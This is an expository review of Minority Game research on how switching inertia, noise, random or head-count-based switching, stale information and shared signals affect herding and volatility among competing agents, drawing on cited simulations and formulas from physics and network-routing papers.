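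In Man and Chau's explanation, inertia breaks the cycle, and the resets then spread the agents over more strategies. Chau and colleagues also list both slower switching and differing views as causes. But Man and Chau report no run that used the threshold without the reset, so their results don't show how much each effect contributes.

The reset is not enough by itself, because the agents at I = 0.53 also cleared their scores after every switch and the cycle persisted. Discarding old scores also doesn't necessarily make agents more diverse. In *Minority games with finite score memory*, Challet, De Martino and colleagues simulated agents that all gradually forgot old results at the same rate. At an alpha of 0.1, giving agents an initial preference for one of their strategies lowered volatility if they remembered everything, but not if they forgot old results. Man and Chau's reset probably increases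 diversity only because each agent clears its scores at a different time.

Diversity can greatly reduce herding without a switching threshold. Wong and colleagues gave each agent's strategies random head starts but left the other standard rules unchanged, so agents still switched as soon as their other strategy was ahead. Volatility at low alpha fell substantially. Over a middle range, it was inversely proportional to their measure of diversity, the total number of head-start points split among each agent's strategies, divided by the number of agents.

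Head starts work by reducing the number of agents that switch in the same round. In one of Wong and colleagues' examples, each agent's two strategies start with 16,383 points split randomly between them. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 128 points, and only a little over 1% of the agents start within one point of a tie. The others won't switch until their scores have moved much further. The population therefore reacts slowly, even though each agent follows the standard switching rule.

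Liu and Liaw, in *Self-organization behavior in a constrained minority game*, kept the standard scores, which all agents share, but let only one agent switch in each round. Whatever the alpha, volatility fell close to the lowest value they could find by choosing one strategy for every agent. So a population can become calm even when all its agents score strategies identically. However, with 1,025 agents and M = 6, the variance repeatedly jumped without warning and then slowly declined. The rule is also stricter than inertia, because it prevents agents from switching at the same time even when many of them would otherwise do so.

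Agents that revise their strategies less often can produce more volatility if they still revise them together. In *Minority Games with heterogeneous timescales*, 160 agents that all revised their choice of strategy simultaneously, once every several rounds, had higher volatility at an alpha of 0.2 than agents that revised every round. Man and Chau's agents have less of this problem because their thresholds and resets spread out their switches.

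Liaw comes closest to the missing run. He describes agents that switch only when another strategy is many points ahead, with no reset, and finds that the split moves closer to even over time. But in the simulation he plots, each agent starts with a 30-point lead for one of its strategies and then follows the standard rules. Once that lead is gone, the agent no longer needs a large gap to switch, so the simulation is closer to Wong and colleagues' experiment with head starts than to a test of a lasting threshold.

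The results at high alpha are better evidence that slowness itself matters. Wong and colleagues' head starts made no difference there, but Man and Chau's agents still improved at some levels of inertia. *Minority Games with heterogeneous timescales* also reports slightly lower volatility at high alpha when part of the population revises less often, even though those agents revise together. But herding is a problem at low alpha, where the evidence still doesn't separate the two explanations.

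Removing the reset alone would not separate them, because it would also change how often agents switch. Suppose an agent with I = 0.9 drops a strategy that is 16 points behind. With the reset, the new strategy starts level with the old one, and a two-point deficit after one round is enough to send the agent back. Without the reset, the new strategy starts 16 points ahead and must lose that whole lead before the agent considers returning. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds so that agents with and without the reset switched equally often.

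## Does switching at random work as well?

Random switching can keep the two sides much closer to even than coin tosses would, but only if the chance of switching is small enough for the size of the group. In the simplest version, from Reents and colleagues, winners stay and each loser switches independently with probability p.

These agents need to know only whether they won, and giving them a memory does not change the waste. Reents and colleagues also consider agents that each hold one table listing a side for every possible signal, and change its entries individually with probability p when they lose. The average loss is the same for any number of signals, so the crowding ratio, which largely determines volatility in the original game, has no effect here. Volatility depends only on p and the number of agents, N.

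### How many losers can switch?

Suppose that 1,001 agents switch sides with probability p = 0.5 after a loss, and 667 of them are on side A. Those 667 lose, and about half of them move to B, which grows from 334 agents to about 667. In the next round, the agents on B lose and about half of them move to A. The majority changes sides every round, and its share of the agents settles at 1/(2 − p). At that share, the number of losers who stay equals the number of agents who won, so the two sides swap sizes.

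For large groups in which many agents switch each round, Reents and colleagues derive

σ² = N[Np² + 4(1 − p)]/(2 − p)²

The part with Np² comes from the swing between the sides, and it still grows with the size of the group after we divide by N to get the volatility. The other part comes from chance in individual decisions and never adds more than 1 to the volatility.

If p is very small, a different formula applies. Write p as 2x/N. About half the agents lose each round, so x is roughly the number who switch. As long as x is much smaller than N, the variance is

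σ² = 1 + 4x + (4/3)x²

The formula does not depend on N, so if five agents switch per round, σ² is about 54 whether the group has a thousand members or a million. The 1 in the formula is the lowest possible σ² for an odd number of agents. The rest arises because too many agents often leave the majority. If the majority is two agents above half and five of its members leave, the other side becomes the majority. Reents and colleagues compared this solution with a numerical one for 801 agents and found excellent agreement.

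The table applies the first formula to the top three rows and the second to the last, all for 1,001 agents.

| p | Agents switching per round | Typical split | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001:0 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 334 | 667:334 | 112 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 556:445 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 504:497 | 0.05 |

An agent with p = 0.2 switches after only one loss in five, but the group still does 13 times worse than if everyone tossed coins, and with 10,000 agents it would do about 125 times worse. Private randomness doesn't prevent a swing when all the losers have the same substantial chance of moving. The agents decide independently, but the number who switch is still predictable, at about 111, give or take 9.

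At p = 0.01, the two sides differ by only 6 agents on average, compared with about 25 for coin tosses. Setting the second formula equal to N gives the p at which this advantage ends. For 1,001 agents, it is about 0.05, or 26 agents switching per round. In larger groups, this limit is close to √(3/N), so it halves when the group size quadruples. A p of 0.01, which works well for 1,001 agents, gives a volatility above 3 for 100,000.

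Agents therefore need a rough idea of how many others are playing before they can choose a suitable p. The critical inertia that Man and Chau calculated for their threshold depends on the length of the agents' memory, not on the size of the group.

Agents could also adjust p to the size of the imbalance. *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game* (2025) uses such a rule in a game with many locations, where each agent has a current location and an alternative. If the current location holds n agents and the alternative holds m, the agent switches with probability (n − m)/2n when n is larger, and otherwise stays. With a split of 600:400, each agent on the crowded side switches with probability 1/6. About 100 of them move, give or take 9 by chance, so the sides end up nearly even and the next correction is much smaller.

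A second rule in the same paper compares the agent's location with the average over all locations. With two locations, this rule halves the chance of switching, so about 50 agents would move and the split would become 550:450. Both rules need current head counts, which agents in the standard game don't have.

### The Thermal Minority Game

In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues added random choice to the original game, which uses strategies and virtual scores. Their agents follow the learning-rate rule. They call the inverse of the learning rate the temperature, T, by analogy with physics, and they call the model the Thermal Minority Game. A higher temperature means more randomness, or noise, in the agents' choices.

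The strategies in this version are lists of numbers instead of tables of sides, so agents also decide how much to buy or sell. The shared signal is random. In simulations at an alpha of 0.1, volatility without noise was above the coin-toss benchmark. With noise, it fell below the benchmark across a more than hundredfold range of temperatures. Noise also helped at an alpha of 0.25, where the group did better than chance even without it.

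At very high temperatures, volatility seemed to return to the coin-toss value. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000), in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*, attributed this to simulations that were too short. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (2000), in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, agreed and estimated that at high temperatures a game with N agents at temperature T needs about N × T rounds to settle. Their original runs allowed 10,000 rounds, which is too few for 100 agents once T exceeds about 100.

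Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000), in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, explain what happens in a longer run. At first, the gaps between an agent's scores are tiny compared with T, so everyone chooses almost at random. The gaps then drift until they are about as large as T, after which the group behaves as it would at a moderate temperature. With this kind of noise, a very high temperature only delays the improvement.

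The two groups still disagreed about whether temperature matters once the game has settled. Challet and colleagues argued that it changes only the speed of the game, but accepted that at low alpha this holds only above a certain temperature, below which the game becomes turbulent. Cavagna and colleagues replied that this was their point, since any temperature above the threshold gives a better result than the original game. In Marsili and Challet's later analysis, volatility at low alpha rises with the learning rate, which supports Cavagna and colleagues on this point.

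### Why noise weakens the oscillation

Noise reduces volatility partly by moving agents from the crowd to the anticrowd. In *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues (2000) let each agent play the worse of its two strategies with probability θ. This multiplies the surplus of every crowd over its anticrowd by 1 − 2θ, and volatility by the square of that factor.

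In the earlier example of 101 agents with a memory of two rounds, about 23.7 agents used the top strategy and 1.6 used its opposite. With θ = 0.25, these numbers become 18.1 and 7.1, so the surplus is half as large. Volatility falls by three quarters, from 8.3 to 2.1.

Simulations with 101 agents agreed well with the theory up to θ = 0.35. Beyond that, the simulated volatility levelled off, while the predicted volatility kept falling towards zero. They differ because the simple theory uses the average number of agents on each strategy and ignores chance variation around it. At θ = 0.5, where agents toss a coin to choose between their strategies, the simulated volatility was about 0.8.

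This theory doesn't follow the oscillation from round to round. Coolen, Heimel and Sherrington (2001), in *Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game with Inhomogeneous Decision Noise*, do so for the first few rounds. They use a version of the game in which agents update their scores only after averaging over all possible signals, and they solve it for infinitely many agents. They distinguish two kinds of noise:

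- With additive noise, an agent adds a random number to the gap between its scores before deciding which strategy is ahead. A large lead can outweigh the noise. The rule in the original Thermal Minority Game is of this kind.
- With multiplicative noise, an agent plays the strategy that is behind with a fixed probability, however far behind it is. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, this probability is 16% at a noise strength of 1 and 31% at a strength of 2.

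The difference matters most at low alpha when all the strategies start with equal scores. The first results then create small gaps between the scores. Without noise, even a tiny gap decides what an agent does, and many agents therefore respond fully to very little evidence. With additive noise, tiny gaps have little effect, so only slightly more agents choose the leading strategy than the other one. Multiplicative noise keeps the response abrupt. If an agent plays its leading strategy 84% of the time, it goes from playing the other strategy 16% of the time to 84% as soon as that strategy takes the lead.

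Calculations by Coolen and colleagues agree with this picture. At low alpha, multiplicative noise makes the first swings smaller, but they still grow strongly from one round to the next. Enough additive noise prevents that growth from starting.

If agents have different amounts of additive noise, T, the start of the oscillation depends on the average of 1/T across agents. The least noisy agents dominate this average. If every agent has T = 10, the average is 0.1. If one agent in ten has T = 0.1 instead, the average is 1.09. A small group that reacts sharply to the scores can therefore have a disproportionate effect, even if most agents are very noisy.

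### Where noise does not help

When alpha is above about 0.34, there is no oscillation for noise to damp. Coolen and colleagues find that additive noise then has no effect on volatility. Their simulations do show a weak effect, but this may be because they were not given enough time to settle. Coolen suggests in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* that noise has no effect because of the frozen agents, whose favourite strategy keeps extending its lead until the lead outweighs any fixed amount of noise.

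Multiplicative noise raises volatility at high alpha because it keeps sending frozen agents back to the strategy they have rejected. In simulations by Garrahan and colleagues, volatility there rose steadily towards the coin-toss value as the temperature increased. At low alpha it first fell to a minimum and then rose, so adding more multiplicative noise can eventually increase volatility even if agents have plenty of time to settle.

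Multiplicative noise also moves the border between the two phases. If half the agents toss a coin between their strategies and the other half always play the leading one, the border falls at an alpha of about 0.11 instead of 0.34, according to the equations of Coolen and colleagues. For the same number of possible signals, the group could be about three times as large before entering the phase where herding occurs.

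Head starts also make noise less necessary. When Garrahan and colleagues gave agents random initial gaps between their scores and added no noise, volatility stayed below the coin-toss value at every alpha they tried.

### Limiting how many agents switch

Liu and Liaw's rule lets only one agent change strategy per round, and it needs neither noise nor a threshold. To explain the sudden jumps in volatility that interrupt the calm, they compare the game to a sand pile, where most falling grains settle but one occasionally sets off an avalanche. In the game, when one agent switches strategy, its responses to other signals change too, which can prompt further switches that make the split much less even.

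The jumps had no typical size. With a memory of six rounds, a jump ten times as large was about ten times as rare, up to a maximum that increased with group size. With a memory of five, a jump ten times as large was about 3,000 times as rare. The order of switching also affected volatility. Liu and Liaw searched for an agent to switch by going down a fixed list from a random starting point, and the minimum volatility rose as they allowed more starting points.

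The 30-point head start in Liaw's simulation reduces simultaneous switching without anyone enforcing a limit. It makes agents reluctant to switch only until their first switch and, like Wong and colleagues' head starts, leaves few of them close to a tie. After each of the 256 signals possible with an eight-round memory has appeared once, the score gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, only about 3% as many agents are at a tie as in a game without the head start.

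Since most agents keep their strategies, the same side tends to win again when a signal returns. The few that switch join that side, so the split moves slightly closer to even each time. In Liaw's simulation of 10,001 agents, this steadily raised the share of winners.

A few agents who never adapt can have a similar effect. Liaw made 3.5% of the agents choose side B every time, while the others followed the standard rules. Side A then won each of the first 256 rounds, so strategies that favoured A built up a lead. After that, the game resembled one with a head start, and the agents split more evenly between the sides. In the long run, the agents who always chose B won as often as the others. The share of such agents has to suit the length of the memory, and by Liaw's formula it would be about 10% for a memory of five rounds.

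Liaw concludes that the crucial step is to reduce the number of agents who switch strategies at the same time. His simulations and the one-switch rule support this, as does the rule of Reents and colleagues when p is small. The Thermal Minority Game supports it less clearly. At high temperatures, agents with similar scores change strategy about every other round, so a large part of the population may switch at once. They cause little herding because most of their switches are unrelated to the last result and cancel out. So only the number of agents who make the same move in response to the same result has to be small.

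Switching rarely still has an advantage over switching often and independently, because independent moves add chance variation. With 1,001 agents and five switches per round, the rule of Reents and colleagues gives a volatility of 0.05. Very slow learners without initial preferences lower it only to about 0.44 at an alpha of 0.1.

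## How slow should agents be, and would they choose to be slow?

Slow agents waste little once the two sides are nearly even, but they take longer to get there. Suppose 1,000 agents all start on side A, and each leaves with probability p per round until the sides are level. After t rounds, the share still on A is (1 − p)^t. It falls to one half after about 0.69/p rounds (0.69 ≈ ln 2), which is 7 rounds at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.01.

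The agents respond to a change in capacity at the same pace. Suppose 1,000 drivers split evenly between two roads, and an accident cuts road A's capacity from 500 drivers to 250, while road B has room for the rest. At p = 0.01, the surplus drivers again take 69 rounds to leave. If road A can still carry 400 drivers, the surplus takes 22 rounds to leave.

Larger groups face a harsher trade-off. With the fixed-probability rule, p must stay below about √(3/N) for the group to do better than coin tosses. At that limit, a group that starts entirely on one side takes about 12 rounds to balance with 1,001 members and about 400 with a million. For only five of the million to switch per round once the sides are even, p must be 0.00001, and balancing then takes about 69,000 rounds.

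### Matching the chance of switching to the imbalance

A fixed p has to suit the last few moves, when only a handful of agents are on the wrong side, but agents also use it when hundreds are on the wrong side. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, avoid much of this trade-off by letting p depend on the size of the imbalance. In their model, N = 2M + 1 people each choose between two restaurants every evening and afterwards learn how many went to each. If the crowded restaurant had M + 1 + Δ customers, Δ of them would have to leave to make the split as even as possible. Under the rule, everyone at the quiet restaurant stays, and everyone at the crowded one switches with a probability of about Δ/M when Δ is small compared with M. On average, about Δ people then switch.

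For example, if 2,001 people split 1,401:600, Δ is 400. To make about 400 people leave the larger group, each of the 1,401 must switch with probability 0.29. The number who actually switch varies by about 17 either way, so the next Δ is around 17, the one after that around 4, and the next around 2. With a fixed p of 0.01, the same correction would take 33 rounds.

Each round replaces Δ with roughly its square root. A Δ of 1,000,000 becomes 1,000, then 32, then 6, then 2. The settling time therefore grows only as log log N, so squaring the size of the group adds about one round.

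Even-Dar and Mansour had already proved a bound of this kind in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, for computer users who share two identical network links. Their BALANCE rule gives each user on the busier link the same chance of moving as the head-count rule for the parallel Minority Game. The speed depends on the users being alike. They construct a case in which n users fall into √n classes, and a user in one class carries n² times as much traffic as a user in the class below. The classes settle largely one after another, starting with the heaviest. Settling takes at least on the order of √n rounds, even with two links, under any rule that no user would gain by breaking.

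Like that rule, the faster rule needs a current head count, but the count doesn't have to be exact. If everyone estimates Δ at k times its true value, about kΔ agents leave and the new imbalance is about (1 − k)Δ. The imbalance shrinks if k is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the crowd overshoots by more than the original imbalance, as in Marsili and Challet's simplest model.

### When the report is out of date

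In many systems, agents have outdated information about how crowded each option is. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) models this with a bulletin board that lists the delay on every link of a network and changes only at intervals. Each agent controls a negligible share of the traffic. At random times, it looks at another path and decides whether to switch to it.

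If agents always switch to the path with the shorter posted delay, traffic oscillates no matter how often the board updates. Between updates, the board keeps showing the same path as faster, so agents keep moving to it even after it has become slower.

Scherrer and Perrig (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, calculate the size of these swings for two identical paths when the information is always T units of time old. If each agent reconsiders r times per unit of time on average, the busier path's share of the traffic peaks at

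1 − 1/(2e^(rT))

Suppose agents reconsider every ten minutes on average. The peak is 55% if their information is one minute old and 82% if it is ten minutes old, in which case a full oscillation takes about half an hour. The peak depends only on rT, the rate of reconsideration times the age of the information, so halving either one lowers the peak by the same amount, but neither change eliminates the oscillation.

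Road traffic adds its own delays. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes simulated drivers who choose between a freeway with a stalled car and a bypass. Once congestion sent drivers onto the bypass, choosing routes by reported travel times always led to oscillations, even though the reports were smoothed averages. Each swing lasted around 1,000 seconds, mainly because the queue near the stalled car took that long to clear.

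Fischer and Vöcking's remedy is a smooth rule, under which an agent moves to a faster path with a probability that depends on how much time it would save. As the paths' delays become equal, the savings shrink and fewer agents switch. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) proves that, if agents migrate slowly enough, the traffic converges to a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no agent can shorten its delay by changing path. This holds for any finite time between updates and any limit on how steeply delays rise with traffic, if the migration rate is reduced in inverse proportion to both. So if the board changes half as often, agents may move only half as fast. The theorem covers a large class of smooth rules, but it treats traffic as a continuous flow and so leaves out the chance variation of a finite group.

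Two identical paths show where this condition comes from. Let an agent that reconsiders switch with a probability of μ times the posted difference in cost, and let s be the slope of each path's cost as its share of traffic rises. Suppose one path has a share of ½ + x when the board changes, where x is small. The posted difference is then 2sx, and about half the traffic is on the costlier path, so traffic crosses over at a rate of rμsx. By the next update, after a time T, the deviation is

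x(1 − rμsT)

It dies out if rμsT is below 2, and does so without overshooting if rμsT is at most 1. The largest safe μ is therefore inversely proportional to both s and T.

A constant delay gives slightly different limits. Scherrer and Perrig simulated the rule with r = 1, s = 1 and T = 2. At μ = 1 the oscillation persisted, at μ = 0.5 the traffic overshot but settled, and at μ = 0.1 it approached an even split without overshooting. Near that split, their equation becomes x′(t) = −rμs x(t − T). Its solutions decay to zero if rμsT is below π/2, and they need not overshoot if it is at most 1/e. For the simulated r, s and T, the limits on μ are about 0.79 and 0.18, which fits all three results.

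The age of the report also limits how fast agents following this rule can adjust without overshooting. At the largest μ that avoids overshooting, the deviation shrinks by 63% in each period of length T. If the report is ten minutes old, the agents need about ten minutes to remove 63% of a small imbalance.

### Would selfish agents follow these rules?

Agents may not want to follow a rule that is good for the group. Even-Dar and Mansour give an example with 400 users on one link and 200 on the other, where BALANCE makes each user on the busy link move with probability 1/4. If the others follow BALANCE, a user on the busy link expects 299.25 other users on its own link in the next round and 299.75 on the other link, so it would rather stay.

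The temptation disappears if everyone moves slightly less often. If the probability of moving is 99.5/399, or about 0.249, the user expects 299.5 others on either link and has no reason to break the rule. Even-Dar and Mansour show that this version settles about as fast as BALANCE.

Dhar and colleagues adjust their switching probability in a similar way, so that a customer of the crowded restaurant is equally likely to win by staying or by moving. This requires slightly more than Δ people to move on average: 1.15 when Δ is 1, 10.16 when Δ is 10, and about Δ + 1/6 when Δ is large. Customers of the quiet restaurant do best by staying. When Δ is above zero, no customer can improve their chance of winning the next round by being the only one to break the rule.

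When Δ reaches zero, the restaurants have M and M + 1 customers. Any agent that leaves the larger group makes the other restaurant the crowded one and loses again. No agent gains by switching alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to stay. The waste is as low as it can be, but the same M + 1 agents lose every evening.

Dhar and colleagues get out of this state with a reset, in which every agent switches with a small probability. The usual rule then restores the balance. In their simulations of 2,001 agents, about 32 agents switch at each reset under one setting and about 126 under another. Smaller resets waste less, but agents keep their places for longer. The agents could also agree to leave an even split alone for a fixed number of evenings before each reset. Dhar and colleagues don't say how many, because that depends on how much fairness matters relative to efficiency.

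Dhar and colleagues estimate that if some agents are impatient and toss a coin as soon as the split is even, volatility cannot fall much below those agents' share of the population. If 1% of the agents are impatient, the limit is about 0.01, which is still far lower than if every agent tossed a coin.

Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, look for a solution that doesn't depend on an imposed reset. In their co-action equilibrium, each agent assumes that everyone else on its side, having the same information and reasoning equally well, will choose the same switching probability. Zero therefore can't be the best choice for the M + 1 losers, because they would all stay and lose again.

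The best switching probability depends on how much the agents value future rounds. Sasidevan and Dhar give each round λ times the weight of the one before, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the next round counts, and at λ = 0.9 the average look-ahead is ten rounds. When three agents are split 2:1, the winner stays and each loser switches with the probability that maximises its expected payoff. Their formula gives the following values.

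| λ | Average look-ahead (rounds) | Loser's chance of switching | Share of rounds each agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

A loser wins the next round if it stays and the other loser leaves. A high chance of switching makes this happen sooner, but it also makes both losers more likely to leave at once, which puts all three agents on the same side, so nobody wins. Patient agents accept a longer wait and choose a lower chance of switching, and each wins nearly the maximum of one round in three.

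More patience (a higher λ) doesn't always reduce waste. With five agents split 3:2, everyone tosses a coin if λ is below about 0.195. Above that value, the winners stay and the losers switch less often. But between 0.195 and 0.737, waste rises again with λ, because the agents settle on probabilities that narrow the gap between the losers' payoffs and the winners'.

In large groups, agents must be very patient for it to be worthwhile to stop tossing coins at a nearly even split. Sasidevan and Dhar calculate that 1 − λ must be below about 0.85/M^(3/4), which means an average look-ahead of at least 125 rounds for 1,001 agents and about 3,900 for 100,001. The calculation assumes that large groups give up coin tossing in stages, as groups of five and seven do. Sasidevan and Dhar accept that a larger group might instead change its whole strategy at once, which would require much less patience.

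The weak point of a co-action equilibrium is that it assumes nobody cheats. Sasidevan and Dhar argue that if one loser plans to stay put while the others take the risk of moving, all the others will have the same idea. This may be reasonable for copies of one program that receive the same inputs, but it's much less reasonable for agents with different owners and instructions.

### Can a fast agent exploit a slow population?

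Scherrer and Perrig drop that assumption and find that a single agent could lower its own average cost by breaking a smooth rule that everyone else follows. When the population is so slow that the traffic approaches an even split without overshooting, the agent's best reply is to take the lower-cost path at once and use it while the others are still shifting. They show that some other strategy also beats the smooth rule when the traffic overshoots before it settles. The same applies to MATE, an established traffic-balancing algorithm, because it leads to the same equation.

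The gain from moving fast can be large after a shock. Suppose again that 1,000 agents all start on side A and leave with probability 0.01 per round. An extra agent that immediately moves to B wins each of the next 68 rounds, compared with about 19 for an average member of the slow population. The advantage disappears once the sides are even, so fast agents benefit most where capacity or demand changes often.

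But slow agents can also gain from a fast population. In Scherrer and Perrig's model, suppose every agent reconsiders its path every ten minutes on average, always takes the one that was less busy ten minutes ago, and wants to avoid traffic. Averaged over a full swing, an agent's path carries about 58% of the traffic. For an agent that never switched, the average would be 50%, because it would be on the busy path only half the time, whereas most of the others are on the busy path at any given moment. The success of Man and Chau's sticky agents also favours slowness, but a fast agent might still be able to exploit them, because the standard agents they beat don't simply move to whichever side is emptier now.

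An agent benefits from switching quickly when the others leave an imbalance in place for longer than the information takes to arrive, and from switching slowly when they overshoot. Under the rule of Dhar and colleagues, an agent can gain little from either, because the rule removes most of the imbalance in one round. However, the rule depends on a current head count.

Scherrer and Perrig conclude that when information is old and agents are free to choose their own speed, the network operator has to make slowness worthwhile. They propose two mechanisms and prove that no agent gains by being the only one to break the rules of either. In one of them, FLOSS, senders register for one path for a fixed period, and the operator drops the packets of those who use a path without registering. Everyone may renew, but the operator limits the share of senders who may move from the busier path to the other,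 so that the emptier path never becomes the busier one. With a 600:400 split, at most one in six may move, which is also the probability of moving that cooperative agents would choose under the head-count rule.

A serious drawback of FLOSS is that senders can't leave a failed path until the operator detects the failure. The second mechanism, CROSS, lets them reserve a backup path by solving a computational puzzle. The operator makes the puzzle so hard that a reservation is worthwhile only as insurance, and a sender would lose more by giving it up than it could gain by moving to a less busy path. Senders pick their main path at random in each period, and the operator repeats the draw until the split is close to even.

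## Does sharing the same information undo the benefit?

A shared signal alone does not cancel the benefit of switching inertia. The benefit shrinks when many agents also share strategies, and it disappears when the agents are exact copies with no private randomness, because they then all switch at the same time, no matter how slow they are to switch.

### A signal can be false if everyone sees it

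In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the list of past winning sides with a new random string each round and showed the same string to every agent. Strategies still earned points for picking the side that actually won. In simulations of up to 101 agents, volatility was about the same as with the true history, and at some memory lengths it was still lower than if every agent had tossed a coin. But when each agent received a different random string, the group did no better than if everyone had tossed coins.

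The signal works like a label for the round, and it makes no difference where the label came from. If everyone sees label 7, the agents' current strategies determine who goes where, and a strategy that sends an agent to the less crowded side can gradually become that agent's highest-scoring one. If every agent sees a different label, they all use different lines of their strategy tables, so there is no pattern in the others' choices for an agent to adapt to.

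Taking away the shared signal therefore removes both the herding and the coordination. In the earlier example of 101 agents with a memory of two rounds, this would cut volatility from between 4 and 8 to about 1. Near an alpha of 0.34, where agents with a shared signal do better than chance, it would raise volatility to 1.

Cavagna says the coin-toss result holds for every memory length but doesn't show the data, and it probably isn't exact for very short memories. With a memory of one round, one agent in eight holds both the "always A" and "always B" strategies. These agents ignore the signal, and their strategies' scores depend only on which side won, so they would still switch together.

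Later studies found two ranges of alpha in which the true history does matter. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili found that the true history gives lower volatility than random signals when alpha is above about 0.34. In this range, one side wins more often than the other after some signals. If A usually wins after AAB, for example, the next signal is usually ABA, so some signals come up often and others hardly ever. With fewer signals in regular use, the game behaves as if alpha were lower, which in this range means less volatility. Random signals with the same uneven frequencies would have the same effect, so even here the truth of the signal doesn't matter in itself.

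At low alpha the correction goes the other way. Ho and colleagues found that the true history makes large groups more volatile than random signals do, though they saw no difference at alphas between 0.2 and 0.34. With random signals, the strategies' scores don't regularly become equal again, so the gaps between them grow larger and agents keep their strategies for longer. A random signal therefore reduces volatility slightly, in the same way inertia does. Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, accept that the two kinds of history give substantially different results at low alpha.

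### Slow agents with fewer strategies

In Man and Chau's threshold game, agents with a memory of five rounds draw from 2^32 strategies (about 4.3 billion), so two agents hardly ever hold the same one. Chau and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reduced set that Hart and Johnson use, which has 2^(M+1) strategies for a memory of M rounds, or 64 for five rounds.

This restriction hardly changes volatility in the standard game, but it matters a great deal when inertia is above the critical level. In many runs with alpha between about 0.1 and 1, the agents cooperated nearly perfectly, splitting as evenly as an odd number of agents can. In other runs, which differed only in the strategies the agents had drawn, volatility was about as high as with too little inertia. When Chau and colleagues added agents until alpha fell below about 0.1, volatility rose again. It stayed below that of the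 standard game, but above that of slow agents who drew from the full set.

Chau and colleagues explain both results by how agents with opposite strategies pair off and how these pairs break up. If alpha is below 1 and the group is large, the agents can almost certainly each pick one of their two strategies so that everybody has a partner. Agents without a partner keep losing and switching until they find one, so nobody has to arrange the pairs. Inertia helps because the agents don't abandon a good arrangement after a few unlucky rounds.

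With an odd number of agents, one is always left over after the others split evenly between the two sides. Whichever side it joins becomes the majority, so it loses every round. If it holds two opposite strategies and its inertia is below about 0.92, it switches after every round, and the winning sides follow a repeating pattern.

This pattern eventually breaks up the pairs. With a memory of five rounds, the longest pattern takes 62 rounds. In that time, 30 of the 32 signals appear twice, and each side wins once after each of them. The two alternating signals, ABABA and BABAB, appear only once per pattern, and each is followed by the same winner every time the pattern repeats. If an agent's current strategy is wrong for both of these signals and its other strategy is right for both, the current strategy falls four points further behind every 62 rounds. By Man and Chau's random-walk test,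 an agent with an inertia of 0.9 would drop that strategy after about 800 rounds, and no agent would then cancel out its former partner.

A larger group takes longer to pair off. When alpha is well below 0.1, the first pairs break up before the last agents have found partners. In a larger group, more agents also hold each strategy. If 10,000 agents each draw two strategies from a set of 64, about 300 hold any given one. Many of the agents using a strategy adopted it at about the same time and have similar scores for it, so they also reach their thresholds at about the same time.

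Agents who keep switching do badly. Chau and colleagues simulated groups of 4,001 to 16,001 agents with a memory of three rounds and an inertia of 0.9. Agents who had not switched in the last 16 rounds won 49.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who had. Chau and colleagues describe these results as near the critical ratio, but the parameters they list give an alpha of 0.002 or less, which is deep in the crowded range.

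They expect volatility to rise in the same way with the full set of strategies once there are enough agents to crowd that set. They could not test this because the simulation would have needed too much memory and computing time.

### What if the agents are exact copies?

In the extreme case, all agents hold the same strategies, start with the same scores and have the same threshold. Wong and colleagues point out that agents that start with identical preferences and use only public information will keep identical preferences throughout the game. If they also break ties the same way, then in each round all N agents choose the same side, so nobody ever wins and volatility is N, the highest possible value. Inertia can only change how long they stay on one side before they all switch.

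For example, suppose 1,001 copies each hold two strategies, "always A" and "always B", and all start on side A. Each round they spend there, "always A" loses a point and "always B" gains one. If the copies switch when their current strategy is 100 points behind and then clear their scores, they spend 50 rounds on A, move to B together, spend 50 rounds there and move back. Under Man and Chau's test, they move much sooner, because a strategy that loses every round soon does worse than bad luck would explain. The whole group would switch after one round at an inertia of 0.9, after three at 0.99 and after five at 0.999.

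Copies that follow the same rule can make different choices if each draws its own random numbers. If each copy leaves the losing side with a small probability per round, they spread out like the 1,000 agents in the earlier example who all started on side A.

Drawing a random number only once may not stop copies from switching together. Suppose each copy switches sides when its losses exceed its wins by a threshold, which it draws between 1 and 100 and keeps for life, and clears its scores whenever it switches. About ten copies leave A after each round, and after 51 rounds 491 are on A and 510 are on B. Side B then starts to lose. The copies that left A earlier have lower thresholds, but they have also won more rounds on B, which their losses must first offset. The two differences cancel exactly, so all 510 go back to A together after another 51 rounds, and the cycle starts again.

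There are two ways to avoid this. One is for every copy to draw a new threshold each time it switches, so that the copies return at different times. Only about ten have gone back after 14 rounds, which is enough to make the sides level again. The other is for the copies to keep their old scores. Then B is 51 rounds ahead in everyone's records when it starts to lose, and a copy returns only when A has overtaken B by that copy's own threshold. The copies go back ten at a time, lowest thresholds first. This fits the finding of Challet, De Martino and colleagues that initial preferences lower volatility only if agents don't forget old results.

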